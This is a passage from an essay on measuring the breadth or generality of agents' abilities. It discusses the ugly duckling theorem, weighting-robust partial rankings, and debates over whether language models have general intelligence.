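To measure breadth, we also need to know which tasks are alike. Otherwise ten chess openings would count as more variety than chess, driving and cooking. Counting the properties two tasks share doesn't tell us how alike they are if every possible property counts equally. On such a count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Satosi Watanabe derived this result in 1969, and it is called the ugly duckling theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

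The theorem assumes a finite number of things and treats every possible group of them as a property that its members share. Take four tasks: playing the Sicilian Defence, playing the French Defence, cooking an omelette and driving to the station. They form 16 groups, including the empty one. Four groups contain both chess openings, four contain neither, and eight contain only one of them. The counts are the same for the Sicilian Defence and the omelette.

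The same is true of any two tasks on a list of any length $n$. A group can include both tasks, neither, only the first or only the second. In each case, the other $n-2$ tasks can be in or out of the group in $2^{n-2}$ ways, so exactly half of the $2^n$ groups include both tasks or neither.

By this standard, someone who can play two chess openings has skills as varied as someone who can play one opening and cook an omelette. A group containing only the Sicilian Defence and an omelette looks absurd, but to exclude it we have to decide which groups are natural. The theorem explains why the koala problem recurred in the measures of niche breadth and entropy.

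Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, places the theorem in the same class as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds. An object is grue if it is green and is examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest.

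We can define tasks in the same way. Suppose task A is to play chess on even dates and drive on odd ones, and task B is the reverse. Stockfish succeeds about half the time at each.

| | Breadth when the tasks are chess and driving | Breadth when the tasks are A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Person who can do both | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The engine and the person now score the same on entropy, although neither has changed. We could reject A and B because their definitions are longer, but the length of a definition depends on the language. In a language with single words for A and B, "chess" would need the longer definition, "doing A on even dates and B on odd dates".

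### Rankings that hold under many weightings

These theorems rule out a ranking with no assumptions at all. We can still ask for less than a single correct metric, and rank two agents only when every reasonable weighting puts them in the same order. The economist Amartya Sen took this approach to comparing inequality between distributions of income. Applied to coverage, it says that agent $X$ is at least as general as agent $Y$ when

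$$B_w(X)\geq B_w(Y)\quad\text{for every } w\in W$$

where $W$ is the set of admissible weightings. The result is a partial ordering, which puts some pairs in a definite order and leaves others unranked. Set inclusion is the special case where every possible weighting is admissible. If the tasks are all the search problems in Wolpert's theorem, that case is useless, because two searchers with different results each win somewhere. So $W$ has to leave some weightings out.

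One simple rule is that no task may count for more than $c$ times as much as another. Suppose a person can do $h$ tasks that an engine can't, and the engine can do $e$ tasks that she can't. The worst admissible weighting for her gives each of the engine's tasks $c$ times the weight of each of hers, so she stays ahead under every admissible weighting if

$$h>c\,e$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

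| Pair | Tasks only the person can do | Tasks only the other can do | Person stays ahead while $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and chess engine | 900 | 3 | 300 |
| Person and self-driving system | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Person and dolphin | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Person and language model | 400 | 300 | 1.3 |

If one task can count for up to 50 times as much as another, the person always ranks above the engine and the car, but whether the person ranks above the dolphin or the language model depends on the exact weights.

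Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim about engines and cars needs only this kind of agreement. Their greater caution about chatbots also makes sense, because the order of that pair depends much more on the weights.

The rule still depends on how we divide up the tasks, so we also need to decide which tasks are different enough to count separately. The ugly duckling theorem implies that we can't decide this just by counting properties.

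### Who decides what is admissible

It would be circular to call a weighting odd just because it ranks an engine above a person. The reason for excluding a weighting must not depend on which of them it ranks higher.

Some reasons for excluding or weighting tasks have little to do with humans. We could exclude worlds where the past is no guide to the future, because no agent can learn anything there. This helps a rat, a dolphin or a simple learning program as much as it helps a person. Other reasons plainly depend on human interests, as when we weight tasks by their economic value. Grouping tasks depends partly on human judgment. Chess and cooking need different information and actions, which a dolphin could in principle notice too, but people still decide how much those differences matter.

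One way to test for human bias is to list tasks from another agent's point of view. A dolphin's list might include catching fish, following a companion and finding the way back to a feeding place. A person can do these things, though badly in the sea, and Stockfish can't do any of them. Even a list of board games favours the person, because she can learn shogi, Go and draughts, while the engine plays only chess. The engine does better only on a list that is almost entirely about chess.

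Self-driving systems do better on some non-human lists. A bat's list might be locating obstacles in the dark, avoiding collisions at speed in the dark, returning to its roost, finding food and recognising its young. If we count a depot as a roost, a self-driving car passes the first three. A person without a torch passes the last three, so they tie. A longer list would probably favour the person, since a bat also has to find a mate, care for its young and learn which insects to avoid. But the choice of list affects the result for cars more than it does for engines.

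#### Weighting by the volume of space

Weighting environments by the volume of space they fill seems free of any human viewpoint. Nearly all of the universe is close to a vacuum, where an unprotected person would quickly die. A computer with a battery, shielding and a way to lose heat could run Stockfish there, so by this measure the engine would be far broader than the person.

This reversal comes from giving equipment to only one side. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a server without a power source would fail in a desert, and an engine without one would fail in space too. If neither side has equipment, they tie in space and the person does better on Earth. If both have equipment, a person in a spacecraft can hold a conversation, repair a machine and play chess.

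The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard such use of equipment as evidence of human generality. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in machines they built, while a falcon would drown in the sea and a sperm whale can't fly. Human ancestors never faced these problems, so evolution can't have supplied a special instinct for each.

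### Generality as a matter of degree

Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes to the question in their title. They agree with LeCun that human intelligence isn't universal, since people can't learn to play chess as well as the best engines. But they think generality comes in degrees, and that humans have far more of it than Deep Blue, which couldn't play draughts or drive to a shop and buy milk. They place the methods behind AlphaGo between Deep Blue and humans, because variants of those methods also learned chess and Atari games.

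They judge generality by how much an agent can learn and whether it can reuse what it learns. In their example, Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in the town and plan around traffic. Alice would need to memorise 90 routes to get from each of ten destinations to every other, and an eleventh destination would add 20 more. Beth would only have to find the new destination on the map.

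Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't say how to quantify challenges and environments. Their comparison of humans with Deep Blue doesn't need such a theory if the two rank in the same order under every reasonable weighting of challenges and environments. They would need something closer to a metric to rank a person against another fast learner.

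### Fair standards for language models

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

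In an account for the University of California, Johnson explains that for Chen and colleagues, general intelligence requires breadth across several domains and depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a human-like way of thinking. An octopus can control eight arms independently and humans can't, but nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

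This is a strong argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people, but it doesn't show that the standard itself is free of human bias. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and later call it anthropocentric to demand a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

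Chen and colleagues also set aside LeCun's position. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, quotes a passage in which they assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent and philosophically interesting, but too disconnected from most discussion of AI. They therefore conclude only that current language models are general if individual humans are.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a different objection, that a large enough lookup table could answer any typed question without any intelligence. Such a table would be impossibly large in practice, since 30 symbols allow about $5\times10^{147}$ possible messages of 100 characters. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because his point is that correct answers alone don't prove intelligence. But the table would be extremely broad by a metric that only counts tasks. That breadth could be real even if Maudlin is right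 about the table's intelligence, so his objection weakens Chen and colleagues' claim about intelligence more than their evidence that language models are broad.

Their tiers are much less useful for comparing agents that don't use language. Stockfish and an octopus both fail the lowest tier because they can't hold a conversation, even though the octopus can hunt, hide and learn. To rank the two, we would need tasks that aren't limited to what humans or language models do well.
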